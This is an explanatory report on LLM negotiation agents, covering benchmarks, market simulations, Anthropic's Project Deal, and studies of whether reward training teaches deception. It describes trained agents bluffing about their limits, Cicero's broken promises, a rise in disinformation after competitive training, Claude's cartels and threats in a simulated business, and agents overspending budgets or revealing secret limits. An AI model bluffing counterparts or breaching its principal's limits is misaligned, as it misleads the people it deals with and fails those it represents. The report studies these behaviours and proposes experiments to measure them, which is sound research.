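GPT-4o and the people reached similar totals in different ways. People tended to propose swapping equal numbers of chips. LLM agents often offered more chips than they requested, sometimes at a loss, and other LLM agents usually accepted. The LLM agents also traded away chips early that they later needed for better trades.

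A group's total surplus can hide how much an agent gives away. Suppose a blue chip is worth $0.20 to Ann and $0.90 to Ben, and a green chip is worth $0.50 to each of them. If Ann gives Ben one blue chip for one green, she gains $0.30 and he gains $0.40. If she gives him two blue chips for one green, she gains $0.10 and he gains $1.30. The second trade doubles the group's surplus, from $0.70 to $1.40, because it moves two blue chips instead of one to the person who values them more.

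Qian and colleagues never mixed people, LLM agents and Bayesian agents in the same group, so generous agents always met other generous ones. A Bayesian agent could probably have taken advantage of GPT-4o. The Bayesian agents made tough proposals but accepted any trade that benefited them. When a proposal was refused, the agent lost only one turn and learned more about the other players' values. It would lose more by making tough proposals in a market where partners who refuse leave for good.

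Both LLMs date from 2024. The team also tried two newer ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but they couldn't reliably propose valid trades.

*SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026) uses a more complicated economy from the board game Sidereal Confluence. Players own machines that turn some resources into more valuable ones, but they start each turn without all the inputs they need. They negotiate binding trades in ordinary language, run their machines, and then bid secretly for colonies and technologies that pay off later. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini.

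When one model controlled every player, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored highest. Most models followed the rules but misjudged what things were worth. For example, they gave up more for ships, which serve as currency in the auctions, than the game's assigned value. This may not always be a mistake, since an extra ship can win an auction. Feng and colleagues also found that models bargained passively and invested poorly for the long term.

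### Simple programs that beat language models

A program that follows a few fixed rules can beat many LLMs at a game that combines bargaining, bidding and bluffing. *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) tested this with a card game in which four players collect sets of four animals. A player's score is the total value of their completed sets multiplied by the number of sets, so three sets worth 1,250 in total score 3,750, more than the 3,600 for two sets worth 1,800. Players buy animals at auction or challenge a rival for one with a face-down offer of money. The rival can accept without seeing the amount or make a hidden counteroffer. Some money cards are worth nothing, so players can bluff.

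The seven LLMs were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.4 Nano and DeepSeek V3.2. They played 242 games among themselves and against three programs. The best program, TrackerAgent, records every card and payment it has seen and bids just above what it estimates its rivals can afford. It ranked above six of the LLMs, though it was almost tied with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Another program, which simply tries to complete sets, ranked above five of them.

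Gemini 3 Flash clearly beat all the programs and won 73% of its games in the main ranking, against 54% for TrackerAgent. The weaker LLMs bid money they didn't have, raised their own bids and started trades when they were bankrupt. Their prompts contained the same information that TrackerAgent used, so they lost because they used it badly. But Müller and Müller chose the models for their low cost and set them to low reasoning effort. A leading model set to higher reasoning effort might avoid these errors.

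*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) uses a freight market in which many parties compete but negotiate only over price. Every shipper bargains with every carrier for up to 12 turns. A matching procedure then pairs them, favouring cheaper carriers for shippers and higher-paying shippers for carriers. An agent can therefore agree on a price and still lose the job to a rival.

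The researchers, some of them at a freight technology company, built nine different kinds of program. One learned to bargain by trial and error in isolated negotiations. As a carrier, it found a match in 62% of rounds when the market was balanced but only 16% when shippers were scarce, and its average margin fell from $90 to $41. When carriers were scarce, it had the highest margin of the nine, $142. It had never trained against rival carriers, so it had no chance to learn that it could lose the job by holding out for a good price.

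The team also tested nine open-weight LLMs from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The models had 1 to 72 billion parameters and were released in 2024 or early 2025. In 36 comparisons with the two strongest programs they faced, the LLMs lost significantly in 32 and won none. The best LLM, Llama 3.3 70B, had the highest average profit of any shipper, $1,264, but its lead over the programs was not significant. These models are much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, so the results are poor evidence that specialised programs will keep their advantage.

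Some LLMs gained from failing to trade. The largest DeepSeek model ran so slowly on the researchers' computer that it usually exceeded the 90-second limit, and it found a match in only one of 40 rounds. Yet as a carrier it scored significantly better than the simplest program, because a missed deal counted as zero while the program lost an average of $61 per round by accepting prices that were too low.

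### Why rankings depend on the field of opponents

An agent's average score in these games depended on its opponents, as it did in the price tournament that o3 led. In Cattle Trade, most LLMs won more often when two of their three opponents were EconomyAgents, the weakest of the programs. Against two TrackerAgents, only Gemini 3 Flash still won a majority of its games. In SidConArena, models also ranked somewhat differently in mixed games than in games where one model controlled every player. Feng and colleagues ran only 20 mixed games, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

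Meta-game analysis treats the choice of agent as a game of its own. Researchers measure how well each agent does against every other, then ask which agent a principal should choose, given what other principals choose. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of social dilemmas, presents results this way, with a table of what two players earn when each picks an LLM to play for them.

Suppose principals can choose between a tough agent and a flexible one to bargain over a surplus of $30. Two flexible agents split it evenly. A tough agent facing a flexible one gets $20 of it. Two tough agents agree only 40% of the time and split the surplus evenly when they do, so each gains $6 on average.

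| Your agent | Gain against a tough agent | Gain against a flexible agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tough | $6 | $20 |
| Flexible | $10 | $15 |

If 20% of opponents are tough, the tough agent averages $17.20 and the flexible one $14. If 80% are tough, the tough agent averages $8.80 and the flexible one $11. The ranking reverses although neither agent has changed. A benchmark that happened to include many flexible models would rank the tough agent higher, but if enough principals chose tough agents as a result, the flexible agent would earn more.

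If principals keep switching to whichever agent earns more, the market settles when five ninths of the agents are tough. Each principal then earns about $12.20, less than the $15 each would earn if everyone chose the flexible agent. Self-play would not reveal this, because it measures only what happens when both sides choose the same agent. In this example the flexible agent would score higher in self-play, $15 to $6, but those scores would not show why a principal might switch away from it.

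Even a full table covers only the agents that researchers thought to include. If someone added an agent that can extract its opponents' reservation values, as one agent did in the MIT competition, both the tough and the flexible agent may do badly against it. Principals would then need to know how well each agent hides its reservation value, which the original table doesn't show.

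## Whether training agents to negotiate also trains deception

Most of the LLM agents in these tests received no further training after their developers released them. A firm that wants a tougher agent can train one with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is usually the agent's own gain from the deal.

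Training agents to negotiate might teach them only a narrow skill, such as opening low and conceding slowly. It might instead produce agents that say whatever gets them a better result, in price talks or anywhere else. Those who urge caution fear this second outcome, and several of the main training studies of 2026 did not test for it.

### How reward can favour a bluff

Suppose a buyer's agent is learning to bargain for the bicycle. Its limit is $70, the seller would accept $40, and its reward is the share of the $30 surplus that it keeps, or zero without a deal. A common method, group relative policy optimisation, has the agent attempt the same negotiation several times and compares the results. In four of eight attempts, the agent says nothing about its limit and pays $58. In the other four, it falsely says "I can't go above $50".

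| What the agent says | Result | Attempts | Reward for each | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its limit | Pays $58 | 4 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| "I can't go above $50" | Pays $50 | 3 | 0.67 | +0.22 |
| "I can't go above $50" | No deal | 1 | 0 | −0.45 |

The average reward is 0.45. The software makes the words in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely, in proportion to the difference between each attempt's reward and the average. These differences add up to +0.20 for the four bluffs and −0.20 for the other four attempts, so the agent will bluff slightly more often next time. After thousands of repetitions, it may bluff almost always, even though nobody asked it to lie and the scoring software never processed its messages.

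If the bluff worked less than 60% of the time, training would discourage it by the same calculation, so the outcome depends heavily on how gullible the training opponent is. The agent also has to bluff occasionally to begin with, because this kind of training strengthens behaviour the agent already shows.

### Feigned interest and broken promises

In 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook published *Deal or No Deal?*, in which agents divided books, hats and balls that each side valued differently. The agents first learned to imitate human negotiators and then practised by reinforcement learning, with their points as the reward. Some learned to feign interest in an item that was worthless to them. An agent that wanted only the books might also demand the ball, then give it up as if this were a concession.

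The team had not programmed this tactic. But people use it too, and the agents had learned to talk from human dialogues, so the reward may have strengthened a habit learned by imitation. Lewis and colleagues gave examples of the tactic but not its frequency, so it is hard to say how much the reward contributed to it.

Meta's Cicero (2022) played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Meta used reinforcement learning to train the part of Cicero that chose moves, while a separate language model wrote the messages. Meta's researchers tied each message to the moves Cicero was planning at the time, and described the system as largely honest. Peter Park and co-authors disputed this in a 2024 survey of AI deception. In one of their examples, Cicero, playing France, arranged with Germany that Germany would move into the North Sea, then promised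 to help England if anyone invaded there.

The two sides partly disagree about what honesty requires. A message can match Cicero's plan when sent and still become a broken promise if Cicero replans a minute later. The North Sea promise is harder to excuse because it conflicted with an arrangement Cicero had already made. Cicero is also an example of how a reward can lead to broken promises without training the part of the system that writes messages, if it trains the part that decides whether to keep them.

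### A buyer trained to pay less

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to buy products. The seller was an untrained copy of the same model, and software stopped it from selling below cost. If B is the buyer's budget, C the seller's cost and P the price, the reward for a deal is

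R = (B − P) / |B − C|,

limited to the range from −1 to 1. A buyer who pays $50 for the bicycle gets 0.67. A failed negotiation gives 0, and an offer above the budget or in the wrong format ends the talks with −1. When the seller's cost is higher than the budget, any purchase gives a negative reward, so the buyer learns to leave. Software can calculate all of this from the prices, which is why the team calls the reward verifiable. Nothing in it depends on whether the buyer tells the truth.

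Training took 60 rounds of 512 negotiations each, and the buyer's behaviour went through four stages. In the first 12 rounds it learned to open with much lower offers. By about round 20 it was opening so low that many sellers refused to deal. It then raised its opening offers a little, and the deal rate recovered. From round 30 its opening offers fell again, but this time it still closed about 90% of worthwhile deals. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the buyer's growing skill at persuasion. They did not test the buyer with its messages removed, so better-judged price concessions may explain part of the improvement.

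The untrained and trained buyers each had a budget of $56 for a cologne that was listed at $70 and cost the seller $23.24. The untrained buyer opened at $50, then offered $56, told the seller that this was its maximum, and paid it. The trained buyer offered $10, then $25, then $30 with the words "I can go no higher." The seller accepted. The trained buyer had just noted in its private reasoning that even $35 was within its budget, so it had the facts to know that it could go higher. The prompt included an instruction to get the lowest possible price but none to make false claims.

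The table compares average rewards and deal rates when the buyers faced different sellers. GPT-5.4 was set to high reasoning effort.

| Seller | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 as buyer | Untrained buyer | Deal rate, trained buyer | Deal rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 92% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.18 | −0.27 | 75% | 91% |
| Begging | 0.70 | 0.38 | −0.02 | 77% | 89% |
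| Insulting | 0.50 | 0.23 | −0.16 | 73% | 64% |
| Unyielding | 0.12 | 0.03 | −0.37 | 40% | 7% |

GPT-5.4's rewards against the insulting and unyielding sellers are lower in the paper's main text (0.13 and about zero) than in the appendix, which is the source of the figures used here. The trained buyer scores higher than GPT-5.4 with either set of figures. Against the ordinary seller, it also beat Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with about a trillion parameters, which scored 0.34.

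With the GPT-5.4 and begging sellers, the trained buyer closed fewer deals than GPT-5.4 did as a buyer, so some of its gains meant losing sales that would have benefited both sides. Liu and colleagues count its firmness with begging sellers as a success. That is fair when the pleas are an act, as they were here, but a test with no sellers in real need can't distinguish resistance to manipulation from indifference to hardship.

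The team measured prices, deals and budget violations, but not deception. The cologne transcript shows that the trained buyer could bluff, but it doesn't show whether training made it bluff more often.

### Learning to hold out, then learning to close

Reinforcement learning doesn't always make an agent a tougher negotiator. Bergemann and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, first by having them imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, then by reinforcement learning in negotiations against GPT-4.1.

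Imitation roughly doubled the surplus share in most cases. Against GPT-4.1, the smaller model's share rose from 22% to 41% as a buyer and from 33% to 61% as a seller. But the larger model became so selective as a seller that its deal rate fell from 97% to 49%. Reinforcement learning raised that rate to 99%, and its surplus share as a seller ended at 40%, almost the same as before any training.

Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which was

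R = ½ × (valid commands) + ½ × (commands that ran) + ½ × (consistent offers) + (surplus share).

An agent that walks away gets nothing for the last term, while any profitable deal earns something, so the agent learns to close deals. This may have been reasonable. After imitation, sellers got at most 68% of the surplus in any price range, so a seller that closed 49% of worthwhile deals captured no more than about 34% of the available surplus, less than the 38% the untrained larger model had captured.

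The more serious flaw is that the last term is zero both for a seller who sells at a loss and for one who sensibly leaves. When no worthwhile deal was possible, the smaller model sold to o3-mini at a loss 4% of the time before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning.

But the reward can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues also gave zero for a failed negotiation, yet their buyer became tougher. Their training seller was probably weaker than GPT-4.1. They also set no penalty for drifting from the original model, whereas Bergemann and colleagues did. Rewarding "better deals" can evidently produce quite different agents.

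Bergemann and colleagues did not measure deception either. Their prompt already recommended pressure tactics, so even a rise in pressure after training would have been at least partly requested.

### Feedback from a score that ignores lies

Oh and colleagues used their MERIT score to improve buyer agents in two ways, both without reinforcement learning. In one, they put the score's formula in the buyer's prompt and told the buyer to estimate the seller's cost and its own likely score in private. Across six models buying single products from DeepSeek-V3.2, this raised the average score from 1.58 to 1.75 out of 3.

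They also fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open model, to imitate buyers in negotiations that human raters had preferred. When several products were available, its score rose from 0.99 to 1.46 and its deal rate from 65% to 93%. When only one was available, its score barely changed.

The score does not account for lies, and the team did not count them. Its prompts allowed buyers in the deceptive markets to be "deceptive or cunning". The fine-tuning examples came from one of these markets and included the buyers' private reasoning, so the model may have learned to plan deceptions as well as to make offers. Oh and colleagues warn that such tuning could teach agents to lie. The effects of fine-tuning stay in the model when a company gives the agent another job, whereas the company can delete a prompt.

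### What happened when researchers measured honesty

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Buyer and seller agents haggled over groceries and other cheap goods in up to six rounds of Chatterjee and Samuelson's double auction, sending a message with each price. In some negotiations, only one agent knew the other's price limit. GPT-5.2, which saw both limits, rated the informed agent's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (full openness even against its own interest).

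Five off-the-shelf models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 when they were the only informed party, where a score of 1 means misleading but technically true. In one case, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that would have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price". Despite such statements, informed Sonnet sellers got only 29% of the surplus, because buyers who didn't know the seller's limit opened with bolder offers. The informed side did worse in all five models, contrary to standard bargaining theory.

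Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for its own gain from the deal. The model got better deals and became less honest in several versions of the training. When buyer and seller were trained together, the agents bargained aggressively, the outcome favoured sellers, and the two sides' combined gains were lower than between untrained agents.

This is good evidence that rewarding profit alone can make a negotiator less honest. However, it comes from one small model, and an AI judge scored the honesty, although a second judge from another company ranked the experiments in nearly the same order. The scores also cover only what agents say while bargaining, and an agent that misstates its limit to a buyer may still report accurately to its principal.

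*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) provides weaker evidence. After reinforcement learning in a task based on Craigslist sales, the share of messages with phrases such as "final offer" and "firm limit" rose to 13.3%. This figure doesn't distinguish bluffs from honest statements of a real limit.

### Greater ability or greater willingness

Tilli distinguishes capability from propensity. An agent that deceives more successfully after training may have become better at deceiving, more likely to try, or both. The off-the-shelf models studied by Miceli-Barone and colleagues made misleading claims but gained nothing by them. Training could make such claims more convincing, which would be a gain in capability, or more frequent, which would be a rise in propensity. Better prices wouldn't show which had changed, because an agent can also get better prices by making firmer offers.

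### Competitive training outside negotiation

If rewards for winning make agents dishonest, the effect should also appear in other competitive tasks. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to sell products, promote election candidates and write social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between pairs of messages, and the models learned to imitate the winners. A second training method also taught the models to predict the audience's thoughts. The models had instructions to stay truthful. GPT-4o then checked the messages for false claims and other harmful content.

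| Problem and model | Before training | After imitating winners | After also predicting reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented products, Qwen | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Misrepresented products, Llama | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Election disinformation, Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Election disinformation, Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Social media disinformation, Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Social media disinformation, Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

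Including their measures of populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, El and Zou made 20 comparisons, and the harmful behaviour became more common in 18. The two exceptions were both for Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate. Many of the increases are small in absolute terms. For example, the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing reported in the abstract is an increase from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches. The abstract pairs this rise with a 6.3% gain in sales, but in the paper's tables, that gain comes from the other training method.

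Qwen's sales pitches also became less accurate but won hardly any more customers, so it is unclear whether false claims became more common because they helped win customers or as a side effect of the training.

El and Zou looked for deception only in the tasks they had trained, so their results don't show whether a model that learned to oversell headphones would also mislead a colleague about a missed deadline. They cite Betley and co-authors, who found that fine-tuning a model on narrow, unsafe data could make it harmful or deceptive in unrelated areas, which makes wider spillover plausible. But negotiation training differs from such data because it mixes occasional bluffs with many honest offers. Anthropic's finding that business-specific training contributed to Claude's cartels and threats is more relevant, though Claude behaved that way in a simulated business, much like the setting it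 had trained for.

### Why trained agents might stay honest

Agents can improve their results without lying. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 to negotiate contracts with seven to ten terms as the seller. The reward was the seller's own gain, or −0.3 for no deal, with small deductions for bad formatting and long negotiations. All four sizes used the same training settings, and the improvement ranged from almost nothing for the smallest model to 0.078 for the largest, on a scale from −0.3 to 1.

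With a higher learning rate, which makes each training step larger, the largest seller almost always proposed contract terms in its first message, naming 69% of them on average. Untrained sellers proposed any terms in their first message in at most 26% of negotiations. Opening with a detailed and favourable draft contract is firm but honest. Tabacof and Joglekar can't tell whether these openings caused the improvement. They planned to check deal rates, formatting and length and to read transcripts, but their scores don't count lies. Their reward also makes every deal better than no deal, so any threat by these sellers to walk away would be a bluff.

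Evidence is mixed on whether lying helps agents negotiate. In the deals that Zhu and colleagues analysed, agents that lied more than their opponents tended to get slightly more of the surplus. *Evolving Deception* (2026) compared AI bidders before they had adapted to competition. Strong models without extended reasoning won 80% of the time when their instructions didn't mention deception, and 66% when they had explicit permission to deceive. They still deceived without explicit permission, but less densely, so the result is better evidence for limiting deception than for avoiding it altogether. The paper concludes that deception wins when agents keep adapting.

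Developers can also penalize lies. In the bicycle example, attempts with a bluff averaged a reward of 0.50, and the others averaged 0.40. Deducting 0.30 for every false claim would cut the average for bluffing to 0.20 if the software caught every one. If it caught only a quarter of them, bluffing would still average about 0.43, more than not bluffing. Software with access to the buyer's limit can easily check "I can't go above $50", but it would have trouble checking "my friend paid much less for hers" or a complaint about rent. Such a penalty might therefore teach agents to mislead without stating anything false, which is roughly how the off-the-shelf models in *Used Car Salesbots?* already behaved.

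Models may already learn most of the skill of deception from ordinary training. *The Point of No Return* (2026) collected examples of deception by four general reasoning models that had no instructions to deceive, including false claims to hold a better offer. In the cologne negotiation, the untrained seller told the buyer that it couldn't go below $30, although its cost was $23.24. Negotiation training can't have introduced the bluffing in these cases, but it could still make bluffing more frequent, better timed or harder to detect. This objection is therefore a stronger answer to the fear that negotiation training creates the ability to deceive than to the fear that it makes existing deception worse.

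### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could start with one model and train copies of it in four ways.

| Training | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|
| Reward for the agent's own surplus, with free conversation | The full effect of negotiation training |
| The same reward, but the agents exchange only prices | Bargaining skill learned without persuasion |
| The same reward, with a penalty for false claims | Whether developers can prevent the harm |
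| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | The effect of reinforcement learning in general |

Every copy would take the same tests before and after training, on tasks that don't involve negotiation. It might have to report a failed software test, explain a missed deadline to a manager, or advise a customer whose best choice would earn the company less. In each of these tasks, the agent would know a fact and have a reason to hide it. One version would give ordinary instructions, to measure whether the agent is willing to deceive, and another would order it to deceive, to measure how well it can. Other tasks could test whether the agent exploits people, for example by having a confused customer offer to pay the same bill twice.

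The tests would have to be large. If the original model lied in 5% of the ordinary tasks and a trained copy in 8%, researchers would need to run each model on about 1,060 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should also repeat each kind of training several times. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each seller only once, so they could not estimate how much results vary between training runs.

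If the copies trained with free conversation lied more in the office tasks, and those trained on prices or mathematics did not, the cautious view would be right that the habit of lying spreads beyond bargaining. Developers would have good reason to keep negotiation training out of general-purpose models. If the copies lied more only while bargaining, a company could restrict them to bargaining and warn the people they deal with. If they lied no more often but lied more successfully when ordered to, the main danger would be misuse, and it would matter most who could give them orders. The copies trained with a penalty would also need a check for statements that are true but misleading, since they might have replaced outright lies with these.

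## Who loses when agents of unequal strength bargain for people

A company that trains an agent to negotiate hard will often use it against an agent that wasn't trained to negotiate. If the buyer of a bicycle has the better agent and pays $45 instead of $55, he gains $10 and the seller loses $10. But a better agent may also find a sale that a weaker one would have missed, and then both people gain. The main question is whether stronger negotiators mostly increase the gains for everyone or mostly shift them to the people with better agents.

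### Four markets for the same belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the company ran in December 2025 for 69 volunteers from its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they would sell, what they wanted to buy, their prices and how they would like to negotiate. The answers became the instructions for that person's agent. Each agent had $100 to spend, and the person it represented later received a gift card for $100 plus the value of any sales, minus any purchases. The agents posted listings and haggled in ordinary language on Slack, and closed deals without asking anyone's permission.

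Anthropic ran four of these markets at once, with the same people and belongings in each. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The volunteers did not know how the markets differed or which market's deals they would carry out. It was an all-Opus market, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the volunteers then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

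| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher (not significant) |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower |

These effects are large for such a small market. The average person took part in about five deals in the market that counted, and the median price across all four markets was $12.

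One seller listed a ten-year-old folding bike that needed repairs. When Opus represented the seller, it asked for $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. When Haiku represented the same seller, it sold the bike to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic chose this case as an illustration, and most gaps were much smaller. For the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average.

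### Why it helps to compare an item with itself

If Opus happened to represent the people selling snowboards and Haiku the people selling paperbacks, Opus would get higher average prices even if the two models bargained equally well. Random assignment makes a large imbalance unlikely, but with only 69 people, some could still arise by chance. The folding bike, by contrast, was the same in every market, with the same owner, minimum price and instructions. If items compared this way sell for more on average when Opus represents the owner, the model is probably the cause.

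The evidence for particular pairings is weaker. Opus sellers averaged $24.18 per sale to Haiku buyers and $18.63 per sale to Opus buyers, but those averages cover different items. By the same-item estimate, Haiku buyers pay $2.45 more than Opus buyers, less than half of the $5.55 gap between the averages.

Anthropic also cautions that the pairing of buyers with sellers was not random. If Opus agents were better at spotting bargains, part of their savings came from choosing what to buy rather than from negotiating. Those savings are worth just as much to the principal, but they don't reflect bargaining skill.

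### More trade, or the same trade at other prices

Buyers and sellers gained on price only at each other's expense. If both sides of a sale switched from Haiku to Opus, the seller's agent would push the price up by $2.68 and the buyer's would push it down by $2.45, leaving it 23 cents higher.

The two extra deals per person may not be new gains, because each item can sell only once. An Opus agent that buys a lamp may have kept it from a Haiku agent that also wanted it. The total number of deals allows a rough check. Of the 782 deals across the four markets, 186 came from the all-Opus market whose deals counted, and the other three markets averaged about 199. One of those three was also all-Opus, and the number of deals doesn't measure their value. Still, these totals give no sign that better agents made the whole market trade more.

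People with Haiku may also have done better than they would have with no agent, since few people would bother to haggle over a $12 item themselves. Anthropic did not run a market without agents, so it can't tell whether they did. Of the volunteers it asked, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

### Losses that people did not notice

The volunteers rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant an even deal and ratings towards either end meant the deal favoured one side. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. People were slightly more satisfied with Opus's deals, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, which could also be due to chance.

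Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents might not realise that they are losing. If so, competition between agents would do little to protect them, because customers who don't notice that their agent is bad have no reason to replace it. Ordinary customers would also have less information than the volunteers, who saw their results from all four markets before they answered. The bike's owner could compare $65 with $38, but in an ordinary market would see only one price.

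But the ratings are limited evidence. An average near 4 can hide deals that were unfair in opposite directions, and 28 people are too few to detect a moderate preference. Few colleagues would complain about $2.50, though people might look more closely at a deal over a salary or a house.

### Telling the agent to be tough

Some volunteers asked for a friendly agent, and others told theirs to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic found no significant benefit from aggressive instructions. Aggressive sellers' items went for about $6 more, but these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, a difference that was also not significant.

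The agents could evidently follow instructions about style. When one volunteer asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, his agent played the part throughout the talks, wiping away tears and tipping its dusty hat. But people chose their own instructions, so the aggressive sellers may have differed from the others in ways Anthropic didn't measure. Anthropic notes that its result is in tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies affect how well their agents perform. The results may differ because ten minutes of conversation produces less useful instructions than a carefully written prompt.

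### Whether the result holds for newer models

The volunteers in Project Deal all came from one company, knew one another and had little at stake. Anthropic was also testing its own models, and newer ones have since replaced both. Anthropic's follow-up, Project Swap, published in September 2026, was more controlled. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read. They also ranked ten books themselves, so that Anthropic could check how well the agents understood their tastes.

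Agents ranked 61% of pairs in the same order as their principals did, where guessing would give 50%. The agents traded well with what they knew. The market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented, which better haggling can't fix. In Project Deal, for example, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

The choice of model mattered more than the instructions, as in Project Deal. The 2026 TERMS-Bench results show that gaps between models also persist outside Anthropic.

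### Weak sellers, small budgets and large ones

Project Deal tested agents of unequal strength on cheap goods, while *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and property. It used real list prices and GPT-4o's estimates of what each product cost the seller. Both agents knew the list price, but only the seller's agent knew the cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% below the seller's cost to 20% above the list price. Nine models each played both roles against every model, including themselves.

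To measure the effect of unequal strength, the team compared 39 negotiations that all seven pairs of models had completed. DeepSeek-R1 was the strong agent, and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen2.5 models were the weak ones.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Discount from list price | Price compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2% higher |
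| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 8% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 7% lower |

Sellers with weak agents lost far more than buyers with weak agents, and the list price probably explains much of the difference. Two strong agents agreed on a price only 6% below list, so a buyer with a weak agent could lose little more unless it paid above the list price. A seller with a weak agent could lose much more, because the buyer could push the price down towards cost.

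A 14% lower price can also cut the seller's profit by much more than 14%. If a car costs the dealer $24,000 and two strong agents would agree on $30,000, a price 14% lower is $25,800, and the dealer's profit falls from $6,000 to $1,800. A buyer with a weak agent would pay about $600 more than the $30,000 price. The payments in this comparison averaged about $1.4 million, so the percentages mostly reflect property sales and may not apply to phones.

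Some agents also violated their principals' limits. As buyers, Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%. OpenAI's o3 got the largest discounts of any buyer but still exceeded its budget in 2.7% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Buyers overspent only when their budget was below the list price, so the overspending affected only people with less money to spend. As sellers, Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost in 7.9% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 5.8%.

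Buyers with large budgets sometimes paid more than the list price after revealing how much they could spend. Sellers sometimes asked for this figure early in the conversation. Several models answered, although they had been told to keep the budget secret unless revealing it was necessary, and the seller then aimed for that figure. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 avoided this mistake.

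Average discounts were nearly 9 percentage points smaller with the most generous budgets than with the tightest. Zhu, Sun and colleagues think that agents with money to spare accept the first affordable price. Part of the difference arises because a buyer whose budget is below the list price can't buy without a discount. But a principal who sets an agent's limit for a bicycle at $70 may well get less effort than one who sets it at $55.

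Most of these models were far apart in ability, and GPT-3.5 is now very old. The leading models of 2026 are probably closer to one another, but a similar gap could arise if a shopper uses a small model on their phone and the shop uses a large one in a data centre.

### When the first offer wins

An agent can also fail the person it represents by choosing the wrong seller before bargaining starts. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tests this in Microsoft's simulated market. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted certain items and features, such as tacos and outdoor seating, and an order missing even one of them was worth nothing.

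The customer's gain was V × F − P, where V is the value of a suitable order, F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and P is the price. If a suitable meal is worth $20, a customer gains $8 by paying $12 and $11 by paying $9. A customer who requires outdoor seating loses $8 by buying an $8 meal at a restaurant without it.

This market provides the best evidence that capable agents can increase the total gain. When the search tool gave them the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible gain for customers. With an ordinary search tool, the proprietary models still got customers a better result than they would have had by choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right menu, because the models asked about the other requirements.

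But all the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. A customer's agent may therefore accept the $12 meal because it came first, without considering the $9 one. The customer then overpays by $3, and the better restaurant loses a sale because its software responded more slowly.

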